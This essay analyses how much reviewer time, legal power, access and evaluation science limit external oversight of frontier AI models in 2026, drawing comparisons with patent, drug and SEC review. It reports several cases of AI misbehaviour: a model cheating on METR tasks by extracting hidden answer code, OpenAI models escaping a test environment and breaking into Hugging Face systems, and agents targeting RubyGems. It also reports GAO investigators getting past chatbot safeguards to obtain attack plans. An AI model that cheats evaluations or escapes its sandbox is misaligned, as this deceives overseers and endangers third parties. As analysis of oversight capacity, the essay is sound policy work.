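Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written the day after the report came out. In the report's contents list, the section on misalignment starts on page 17 and the appendix on monitoring starts on page 76. Between them are eight main claims, two of which are split into four further claims each. System cards can be about as long. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 had at least 145 pages in February 2026, since METR cites page 145. The two documents are six months apart but of different kinds, so comparing them does not show whether submissions are getting longer.

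Reviewers probably spend most of their time working out whether the evidence supports the claims, rather than reading. Even at a slow ten minutes a page, a reviewer could read 186 pages in 31 hours, while the DeepMind team spent about 620 hours on one safety case. A short report with a vague argument can therefore take longer to check than a long one with a clear argument.

New models also arrive often. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, about nine weeks apart on average. METR took about as long to review one section of one report. By September 2026 Anthropic had reached Opus 5.5, which METR evaluated before release.

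METR seems to have responded by evaluating fewer individual models. Its list of evaluations has nine reports from 2025 and two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Opus 5.5 in September. It has put more effort into periodic assessments of whole companies, which it considers much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessing each model when it comes out. Company assessments are also more practical because their number doesn't rise with the number of releases.

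### How long testers get

Evaluators who test a model before release usually get it for between a few days and three weeks. The most useful collection of these periods is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked. It includes only models for which someone disclosed a period, and many evaluations have no public dates, so the periods it lists may not be typical of the industry.

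| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
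| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; US centre | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; US centre | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The time reviewers get shows no steady trend. OpenAI gave METR more time for GPT-5 than for earlier models, then somewhat less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models stayed at about a week or less. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the testing periods in the table is that long, although METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before release and could have had 20 business days if its access continued until then.

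The figures may overstate how much testing took place. An evaluator may receive a model seven days before launch and have to report results on the fifth day. The developer may also replace the model partway through testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

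After the tests are run, someone has to interpret the results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

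These periods are also far too short for a review like the one of DeepMind's safety case. To fit 78 working days of effort into three working days, a reviewing body would need 26 people. Over three weeks it would need about five, which is more realistic, but the steps must be done in order because people cannot write good counter-arguments to a case they have not yet understood.

Outsiders have tested models quickly before release and reviewed the written arguments slowly afterwards. All of METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 appeared after customers were using it. By then, weeks of public use had passed without a major incident, which made METR more confident about the model's safety. A reviewer who has to decide before release doesn't have that evidence.

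### How many reviewers would it take?

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a forecast, shows how the effort adds up. Suppose that developers release thirty frontier models a year. Five companies have testing agreements with the US centre, so this means six models from each, or one every two months, close to Anthropic's pace in late 2025. Suppose that each model needs a review in four risk areas, such as biology, cyber, automated research and misalignment, and that each review takes as long as the one of DeepMind's safety case. The work comes to

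30 × 4 × 4 = 480 person-months a year,

which would occupy 480 ÷ 12 = 40 full-time reviewers.

The four main reviewing bodies could conceivably supply forty people between them. That is about a fifth of their technical staff, though most of those staff have other work and no one body could spare forty. The estimate also changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Full-time reviewers |
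|---|---|
| No change | 40 |
| Only ten of the thirty models get a full review | 13 |
| Each review takes one person-month | 10 |
| Each review has a second round that takes as long as the first | 80 |
| Two bodies each carry out their own reviews | 80 |
| Reviewers spend 60% of their time on reviews | 67 |
| Five developers each submit two reports a year, and reviewers ignore individual releases | 13 |

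Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the staff. The effort per review matters most because it could be wrong by the largest factor. The number of risk areas is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two. But METR's on-site exercises took less than one and a half person-months each, while a review with several rounds of questions and its own tests could take 12. At that rate, the example would need 120 reviewers.

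Reviewing companies instead of individual releases cuts the staff needed by two-thirds, but a model released just after one report might not get a full review for six months.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Forty reviewers would be enough only if submissions arrived at perfectly regular intervals and every review took the same time. When they don't, a queue forms. In the simplest model of a queue, one team handles reviews one at a time, in the order they arrive. Submissions arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. If *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use, the average wait before a review starts, in units of one average review, is

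*u* ÷ (1 − *u*).

At 50% load, a new submission waits for the length of one review. At 80% it waits for 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 reviews, and at 95% for 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The wait rises steeply because a team can catch up after a busy period only by using its spare capacity, and a team at 95% load has a quarter as much of it as a team at 80%.

In the example, forty reviewers would be at 100% load, and the queue would keep growing. Suppose instead that each of the four risk areas has its own team of *n* specialists, who work together on one review at a time. Each area has enough work for ten people. A review then takes 4 ÷ *n* months and the load is 10 ÷ *n*, so the average time from the arrival of a submission to the end of its review works out at

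4 ÷ (*n* − 10) months.

With 42 reviewers across the four areas, at about 95% load, a review takes eight months on average. With 50 reviewers, at 80% load, it takes about seven weeks. Adding eight people would therefore save about six months per review, but a manager who looked only at the annual workload might think most of them were unnecessary.

Cutting the average to one month would take 56 reviewers. Cutting it to a week, about as long as the UK institute has had with some of Anthropic's models, would take about 110, and each team of 27 would have to finish a review in four or five days. No amount of hiring is likely to make reviews that fast, because some steps have to be done in order. When the deadline is shorter than about a month, it therefore matters even more than the annual workload.

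The model is crude, and two of its assumptions probably make its estimated waits too long. If every review took the same time, the average wait would halve, to 2 reviews at 80% load and 9.5 at 95%. If all four teams could handle any subject, each submission could go to whichever team was free, and the average wait would fall to about 0.75 and 4.5 reviews at the same loads. A malware specialist can't judge a virology experiment, so complete flexibility is unrealistic, but reviewers who could cover two areas would still shorten the wait to some extent.

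The assumption that models arrive for review at random probably also makes the estimated wait too short, because competing developers may release models close together more often than chance would suggest. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days later. A body responsible for reviewing both models would have had to test them at the same time, even if it had little to review during the rest of the year.

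## Is reviewer time the limit, or is it power, access or science?

Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but it would improve oversight only if reviewers could also see what they need, know how to test it and get someone to act on what they find. In 2026 the limits differed from place to place. Reviewer time seems to have limited UK AISI as long as developers shared their models with it. In the United States, reviewers mainly lacked authority. In the EU, a small staff and an unclear law both held back the AI Office.

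### Oversight as the smallest of four inputs

Suppose that oversight needs legal power (*P*), access (*A*), reviewer time (*T*) and evaluation science (*S*). Score each from 0 to 1, according to the share of the necessary checking it would allow if the other three were unlimited. If none of them can make up for a lack of another, the share of the work that gets done is

*O* = min(*P*, *A*, *T*, *S*).

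An office with *P* = 0.8, *A* = 0.7, *T* = 0.3 and *S* = 0.5 does 0.3 of the work. A stronger law would add nothing. Hiring enough people to raise *T* to 0.5 would raise that share to 0.5, but hiring more would not help without better science. If *T* and *S* were both 0.3, neither hiring nor research alone would help.

Nobody can measure these scores, but the model does indicate what evidence to look for.

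| Limit | Evidence that it binds | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Reviewers find a serious problem and nobody has to act on it | Developers fix problems without compulsion |
| Access | Qualified reviewers are waiting for a model or a document | Reviewers already have material they have not examined |
| Reviewer time | Material goes unexamined, or a larger team finds more in the same model | A small team finds the problem and nothing changes |
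| Evaluation science | Experts with enough time and full access cannot reach a conclusion | Existing tests find flaws as soon as someone runs them |

The formula is too strict, because some inputs can partly replace others. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case made up for missing documents by spending time writing its own definitions. A developer's goodwill can also replace legal power. UK AISI cannot compel anyone, so the formula would wrongly give it a score of zero. *P* should therefore be the developer's obligation to cooperate or its willingness, whichever is greater.

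### Britain: many reviewers and no right to the models

The best evidence that reviewer time matters comes from comparing UK AISI with the US centre. Both tested models under voluntary agreements, and neither could order a developer to change anything, but UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US centre found. UK AISI is unlikely to have found more just because it had longer to test, since the US centre had more time with Claude Opus 4.6, for example.

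The comparison is imperfect because developers choose what to put in a system card, and the US centre may have found problems that developers did not mention or could not publish. UK AISI's close links with other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, may also help it independently of its size. But the simplest explanation is that UK AISI found more problems because it had more skilled people. A new legal power would hardly have helped it find vulnerabilities in models it already had access to.

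*‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) argued in May that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. Four months later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director showed how much this depended on the Americans when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before they shared them with UK AISI. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026).

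Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it initially offered only to US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers".

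The White House only made a request, but developers had reason to take it seriously. Earlier that year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

For Mythos 5.1, access was the binding limit. Twice as many staff would not have enabled UK AISI to test the model before release. Even a British law requiring tests might not have helped, since it would probably apply only to models offered in Britain, and Anthropic was not yet offering this one there.

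The dispute seems to have been short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the rule ever returns, a shortage of American reviewers could leave UK AISI with less time for testing. Suppose a developer allows 30 days for government testing before a fixed release date. If the Americans take 25 of them, UK AISI gets five, however many people it employs.

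British reviewers are also under strain. Koopman reports that several UK AISI staff have been off work with stress. Reviewer time is therefore probably the institute's main limit when developers share their models, as they ordinarily do. When a developer withholds a model, the main limit is access, and the institute has no legal means of regaining it.

### The United States: findings with little influence

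The strongest argument against blaming a shortage of staff is that the US centre's work had little effect on the most important decisions in 2026.

Its political troubles started in April, when Collin Burns was removed after four days as head. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns used to work. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that details of the agreements later disappeared from the department's website.

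In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Some earlier assessments had described significant security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish again where possible. Budd (2026) also noted that Executive Order 14409 assigns the new classified tests of cyber capability to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, none of which houses the centre.

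The same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. The centre, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer the results had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but the pressure on the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access came from Bessent and Wiles. The centre also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

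The government had the power to stop a release, but neither the people who held that power nor the developers had to listen to the reviewers. A centre with 200 staff would have had the same problem, so the binding limit was the reviewers' lack of authority.

Defenders of the staffing explanation can reply that an agency can have influence without legal powers. UK AISI has no formal powers either, yet other parts of the British government use its work. A larger American centre with faster and more detailed results might have been harder to ignore. This argument is plausible for an administration that wants technical advice and has trouble getting it, but less so for one that removed the centre's head and stopped its publications.

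More money alone would probably not solve this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a budget of $20 million would let the centre do slightly more of what it already does, and slightly better. The bill authorising this money would also write the centre's role into law, making it harder for a future administration to sideline the centre. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license and oversee private auditors. Frontier developers would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

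By November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If they are right, the arrangement eases the limit that mattered in June but makes the centre less independent. Outsiders have little chance of telling which view is correct while the centre publishes nothing.

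### The EU: strong powers, few people and an unclear law

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most powerful ones, received additional questions.

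Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news site Euractiv that the office had asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor models after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the safety requests did not go to every developer, because the office was already in close contact with some.

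The EU put more pressure on developers over the autumn. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests too. The office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

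In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines, and the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties in the AI Act rely on developers' own declarations.

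If the safety unit's 36 current staff spent a third of their time on reviews, that would equal 12 full-time reviewers, or 144 person-months a year. At four person-months per review, they could complete 36 reviews a year. If each model needs reviews in four risk areas, that would cover roughly nine models a year, compared with the thirty in the earlier example.

The unit therefore has too few people to examine every frontier model in depth, but enough to examine one or two. A staff shortage cannot fully explain why the Commission has relied mainly on written questions. The powers are only a few months old, and the office prefers to start with dialogue. It may also be unsure how far the law reaches.

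### What the EU learned from developers, and what it did not

The office's first test of that reach came from an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

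OpenAI also notified the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). Benifei's complaint could still be right if the notice arrived after the blog post, or if he was thinking of what members of parliament knew. Either way, the episode is weak evidence of a staff shortage, because a larger office would not have known what was happening inside OpenAI's test environment unless OpenAI reported it or gave the office continuous access.

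A more troubling incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be.

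It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Herbosch thinks OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

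The RubyGems case partly supports both sides of the argument about staffing. A clearer duty might have brought the incident to the office's attention months earlier. But the researchers who found it had no legal powers, so an office with more investigators might sometimes find such incidents itself.

In the EU, then, both staff and legal power limit oversight. Clearer reporting duties would bring in more reports for the same few dozen people to examine. More staff would make better use of the office's existing powers, but they would still depend partly on what developers decide to report about incidents during testing.

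### What the Government Accountability Office found without special access

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing, and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

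GAO reports the time per chatbot but not the number of people, so the staff effort is uncertain. The four sets of conversations took less than 48 hours in all. Even if three people had worked on every conversation, the total would be under 144 person-hours, or less than one person-month. Checking the plans probably took longer, since GAO did its own research and surveillance and interviewed experts. It ran the tests in the spring and finished the report in mid-October.

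The work also required fairly ordinary skills. The investigators needed persistence, familiarity with well-known ways around safeguards, and access to people who could judge whether an attack would work, but they did not need to know how to train a frontier model. Because the tests were covert, the investigators did not need the developers' cooperation.

This suggests that oversight need not wait for more frontier specialists. However, GAO was checking something relatively easy to disprove, since one successful attempt to get past a safeguard shows that it can fail. Even a hundred failed attempts don't show that it will hold, so a reviewer who has to decide whether safeguards are good enough needs far more time than one who is looking for a single flaw.

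GAO's tests also don't show how much danger the chatbots add. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours, which might otherwise have taken weeks or months. The tests don't show which chatbot is safest either, because GAO assigned each one at random to a single scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), and GAO's summary withholds which chatbot produced which plan.

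A small team found a serious problem, and company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety. The limit in this case was power, because no federal body then had a clear duty to make the companies fix the problem.

### Where more reviewers would not help

Science is the main limit on overseeing some risks, whatever the country. METR had the access and the staff to test GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not get a robust estimate because the model cheated, and running the same tests more often would not have helped. The problem may be growing. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing.

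Teams in the same institute can therefore face different limits. A team that attacks safeguards against misuse already has working methods and can probably find more flaws if it hires more people. A team that tries to find out whether a model is hiding its intentions may have no reliable method for doing so.

But developing better methods also takes skilled people's time. At UK AISI the same technical staff have to do both research and testing, so an institute that assigns everyone to test the next release will be slower to develop the tests it needs for later ones. For misalignment, reviewer time and science are therefore often limits at the same time, and hiring helps only if managers let some of the new people work on research.

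## What happens to decisions when reviewers are short of time?

Nobody has yet measured how a shortage of time affects reviews of AI developers. There have been few reviews, and it is usually too early to know which of their conclusions were right. But researchers have studied overloaded reviewers in other fields. The best of this work is on the US Patent Office, where a feature of the pay system lets researchers compare the same reviewer with more time and with less.

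### Less time, more approvals

A patent examiner spends about 19 hours on an average application, which includes reading it, searching earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") and corresponding with the applicant. The patent office sets the hours according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15%, presumably because the office expects senior examiners to work faster. An examiner of AI patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14.

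In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions as a natural experiment. They collected 1.4 million applications that examiners had decided by July 2012 and followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of eight to fifteen examiners, so a newly promoted examiner should get much the same mix as before.

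Patent examiners approved more applications after each promotion. At grade GS-14, they had about half as much time per application as at GS-7, and their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher. The average grant rate was 68%. When Frakes and Wasserman separated the effect of promotion from that of years in the job, the rise was 10.3 points. They estimate that giving every examiner as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner would result in 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

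A higher grant rate doesn't prove that decisions got worse, since junior examiners may have been too strict. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents from GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted in both places than patents from GS-7 examiners. The extra patents granted by GS-14 examiners were therefore weaker than average, although some may still have been valid.

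The main weakness of the study is that promotion changes more than the time examiners have. At the top two steps, examiners also gain the right to sign off some or all of their own decisions, and they might approve more because nobody is checking. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. They also jumped after each promotion and then fell slowly while the examiner stayed in the same grade. That would fit examiners gradually learning to cope with less time. For supervision to explain it, supervisors would have to relax suddenly and then become stricter over several years, which seems unlikely.

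Examiners who run out of time err mostly towards approval because of the law. The office must grant a patent unless the examiner can give a reason to refuse, and an approval needs almost no written justification. But applicants were no more likely to appeal when a hurried examiner rejected them, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research. Wasserman told the US Senate that the office also grants more patents when it is short of money, because it collects fees on the patents it grants.

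### What hurried reviewers leave out

Examiners with less time cut back most on objections that an invention is obvious, which take the longest to prepare. An examiner needs only one earlier document to show that an invention isn't new, but to show that it is obvious, the examiner usually has to combine several documents and explain why a skilled person would have put them together. Obviousness made up about 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14, where examiners have less time, than at GS-7. Frakes and Wasserman found no similar decline in the other grounds.

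Promoted examiners also found less of the prior art themselves and relied more on what applicants gave them. The share of citations they supplied fell by 5 percentage points, or by 2 after allowing for experience. They may have lost some of the time they saved to extra correspondence. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, found that GS-14 examiners exchanged about half a round more of letters with applicants than GS-7 examiners, perhaps because applicants could answer a hasty first objection more easily.

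Food-safety inspectors show a milder version of the same tendency. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of inspections. Inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further visit in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, the fourth restaurant of the day would get about 9% fewer citations than if it had been first. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations on visits that might keep them at work past the end of their shift.

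*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* also reports that inspectors cited more violations just after visiting a place with a bad record, so a restaurant's result depended partly on the inspector's previous stop. The main weakness of this evidence is that citations measure hygiene imperfectly, and kitchens may really differ between morning and late afternoon.

The Counter adds that judges tend to become stricter towards the end of the day. If both patterns are real, tiredness may make people prefer the decision that takes less effort (for an inspector, writing nothing down), but it doesn't make them lenient in general.

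### Fixed and flexible deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to deadlines it agreed with the drug industry in exchange for the power to charge companies fees. It promises to decide 90% of new drug applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

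In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Of these drugs, 14% left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA requires, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA said it could not reproduce these figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

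Carpenter then published a correction. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, the new figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted his team had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA's own records were also missing many.

The correction left most of the gap in place, but the percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. If five of the 13 were misclassified, the near-deadline rate would fall to 9%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

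The comparison is also hard to interpret. A drug approved in the tenth month has been reviewed for longer than one approved in the sixth, so the result can't simply mean that less time leads to worse decisions. The approaching deadline may have led reviewers to drop doubts they would otherwise have pursued, or the applications still open at the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected figures counted as near-deadline, so the two sides were probably using different definitions or periods. The patent study is much stronger evidence, because it compares each examiner's decisions before and after a known cut in hours.

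At the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), overload seems to cause delay. SEC staff review companies' annual reports and send "comment letters" asking about anything unclear or missing. More than 70% of these companies end their financial year in December, so many reports arrive together. In *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, Gunny and Hermis (2020) found that the SEC took longer to send its letters during this busy season, but they found no evidence that it missed more of the serious problems.

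That is the best evidence that busy reviewers can protect the quality of their work. However, the busy season comes at the same time every year, so managers can plan for it. Unexpected work may do more damage. In *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020) examined whether a surge of filings for share offerings and acquisitions, which the SEC also reviews but can't predict, lowers the quality of its letters about other companies' periodic reports. The design is good because a company filing its annual report has no influence over how many others are going public that month.

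The SEC and the Patent Office may differ because SEC reviewers have more flexible time. The SEC can send a letter a few weeks late because the company has already published its report and isn't waiting for permission. A patent examiner has a fixed number of hours per application and a quota to meet, so time pressure affects the decision itself.

### Can a thin review be rational?

Giving reviewers more time may not be worth the money if many of their mistakes don't matter. Lemley made this argument about patents in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001). Economists use "rational ignorance" to mean choosing not to find something out because doing so would cost more than the knowledge is worth. Companies often take out patents to impress investors, to discourage rivals from suing them or out of habit, and never use most of them against anyone. Lemley estimated that at most 2% of patents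 ever lead to a lawsuit and that owners either litigate or license about 5%. When a patent reaches court, lawyers and experts may spend thousands of hours examining whether it is valid. He concluded that it is cheaper to examine those few patents thoroughly than to examine every application a little better.

Lemley then estimated the effect of doubling examination time from 18 to 36 hours. He assumed that an applicant's costs per new application, including lawyers and fees, would rise from $20,000 to $30,000. That would add $1.52 billion a year to applicants' total costs, even with 10% fewer applications. If the office also granted 10% fewer patents, the $2.62 billion spent each year on litigation and licensing would fall by $262 million. Courts struck down 46% of the patents whose validity they ruled on. Lemley calculated that even if the extra hours let the office avoid granting that share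 of all litigated and licensed patents, the saving would be only $1.21 billion.

In their 2019 article, Frakes and Wasserman replaced Lemley's guesses with estimates from the promotion data and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Yearly effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 10% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Litigation costs | 10% lower | 44% lower |
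| Applicants' costs | Up by half per application | Legal costs $301 million lower |
| Total cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Total saving | $262 million | $904 million |

The 27% is equivalent to the 19-percentage-point fall in the grant rate given in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Litigation would fall by more than the number of patents because owners were more likely to sue over patents that hurried examiners had granted. Applications handled at GS-14 led to 1.78 times as many lawsuits as similar ones handled at GS-7.

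The reply is less decisive than it looks from its totals, because the disagreement depends heavily on whether a longer examination creates more or less work for applicants' lawyers. The $904 million saving consists of $491 million in litigation, $112 million in challenges before the Patent Office's own appeal board, and $301 million in lower legal bills for applicants. Without the lower legal bills, the saving is $603 million, less than the $660 million cost. Lemley assumed that longer examinations create more work for the lawyers, while Frakes and Wasserman have some evidence that they create less, since examiners with more time needed fewer rounds of letters.

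Their estimate also leaves out harms that are hard to price. Invalid patents can keep out competitors, raise prices or discourage further inventions. Lemley thought an unused patent did little harm. If the omitted harms are large, longer examinations are worthwhile even if the lawyers cost more.

Lemley's argument also depends on someone checking carefully later. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges argued in 2004 that courts won't reliably correct the office's mistakes, because a patent's owner often has much more at stake than a challenger (reported in IPBiz, *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO*, 2004). For example, a company that defeats a bad patent pays for the lawsuit, while its competitors benefit for free. Duffy (2019) compares rational ignorance with administrative law's general aspiration that agencies give reasons for their decisions. An agency will struggle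 to do that if it chooses not to find out whether a patent is valid.

One compromise is to spend the extra time only where it is likely to matter. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) recommends examining patents on approved drugs more thoroughly, because the office can know in advance that they are important. The article also warns that extra hours alone may not produce better work, since some examiners had copied and pasted their rejections.

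### How much of this applies to AI?

Reviews of AI models have much in common with these cases. Reviewers must use expert judgement, often under a deadline, and they know much less about the model than the developer does. The differences are mostly in the rules surrounding the reviews.

| | US patents | US medicines | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The examiner, to refuse | The company, to get approval | Usually whoever wants to stop a release |
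| Volume | 300,000 to 500,000 applications a year | About 24 approvals a year in Carpenter's figures | Perhaps a few dozen releases a year |
| Standard | New, useful and not obvious | Safe and effective | None settled |
| Later correction | Courts can cancel the patent | The regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug | Developers can change or withdraw a hosted model, but not downloaded weights |

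When voluntary reviewers run out of time, their unfinished review can have the same effect as a favourable one. They have no approval to give, but the developer will normally release the model on the planned date unless someone objects. Even in the EU, a model is restricted only if the AI Office acts. In this respect AI is closer to patents than to medicines, which a company can't sell until the regulator approves them.

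Unlike patent examiners, voluntary reviewers can decline to reach a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. This protects the public only if the developer or reviewer says clearly that the assessment is missing, and doesn't list the reviewer's name as though the work had been done.

Hurried AI reviewers are also likely to skip the same kinds of work as patent examiners. Checking whether a test had enough attempts is relatively quick, but working out whether evidence from several parts of a submission supports its main claim takes much longer. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case made one of its most important objections by looking outside the document, at accidents such as the CrowdStrike crash. A reviewer with three days would probably spend them on the developer's own tests, much as promoted examiners relied more on the applicant's prior art.

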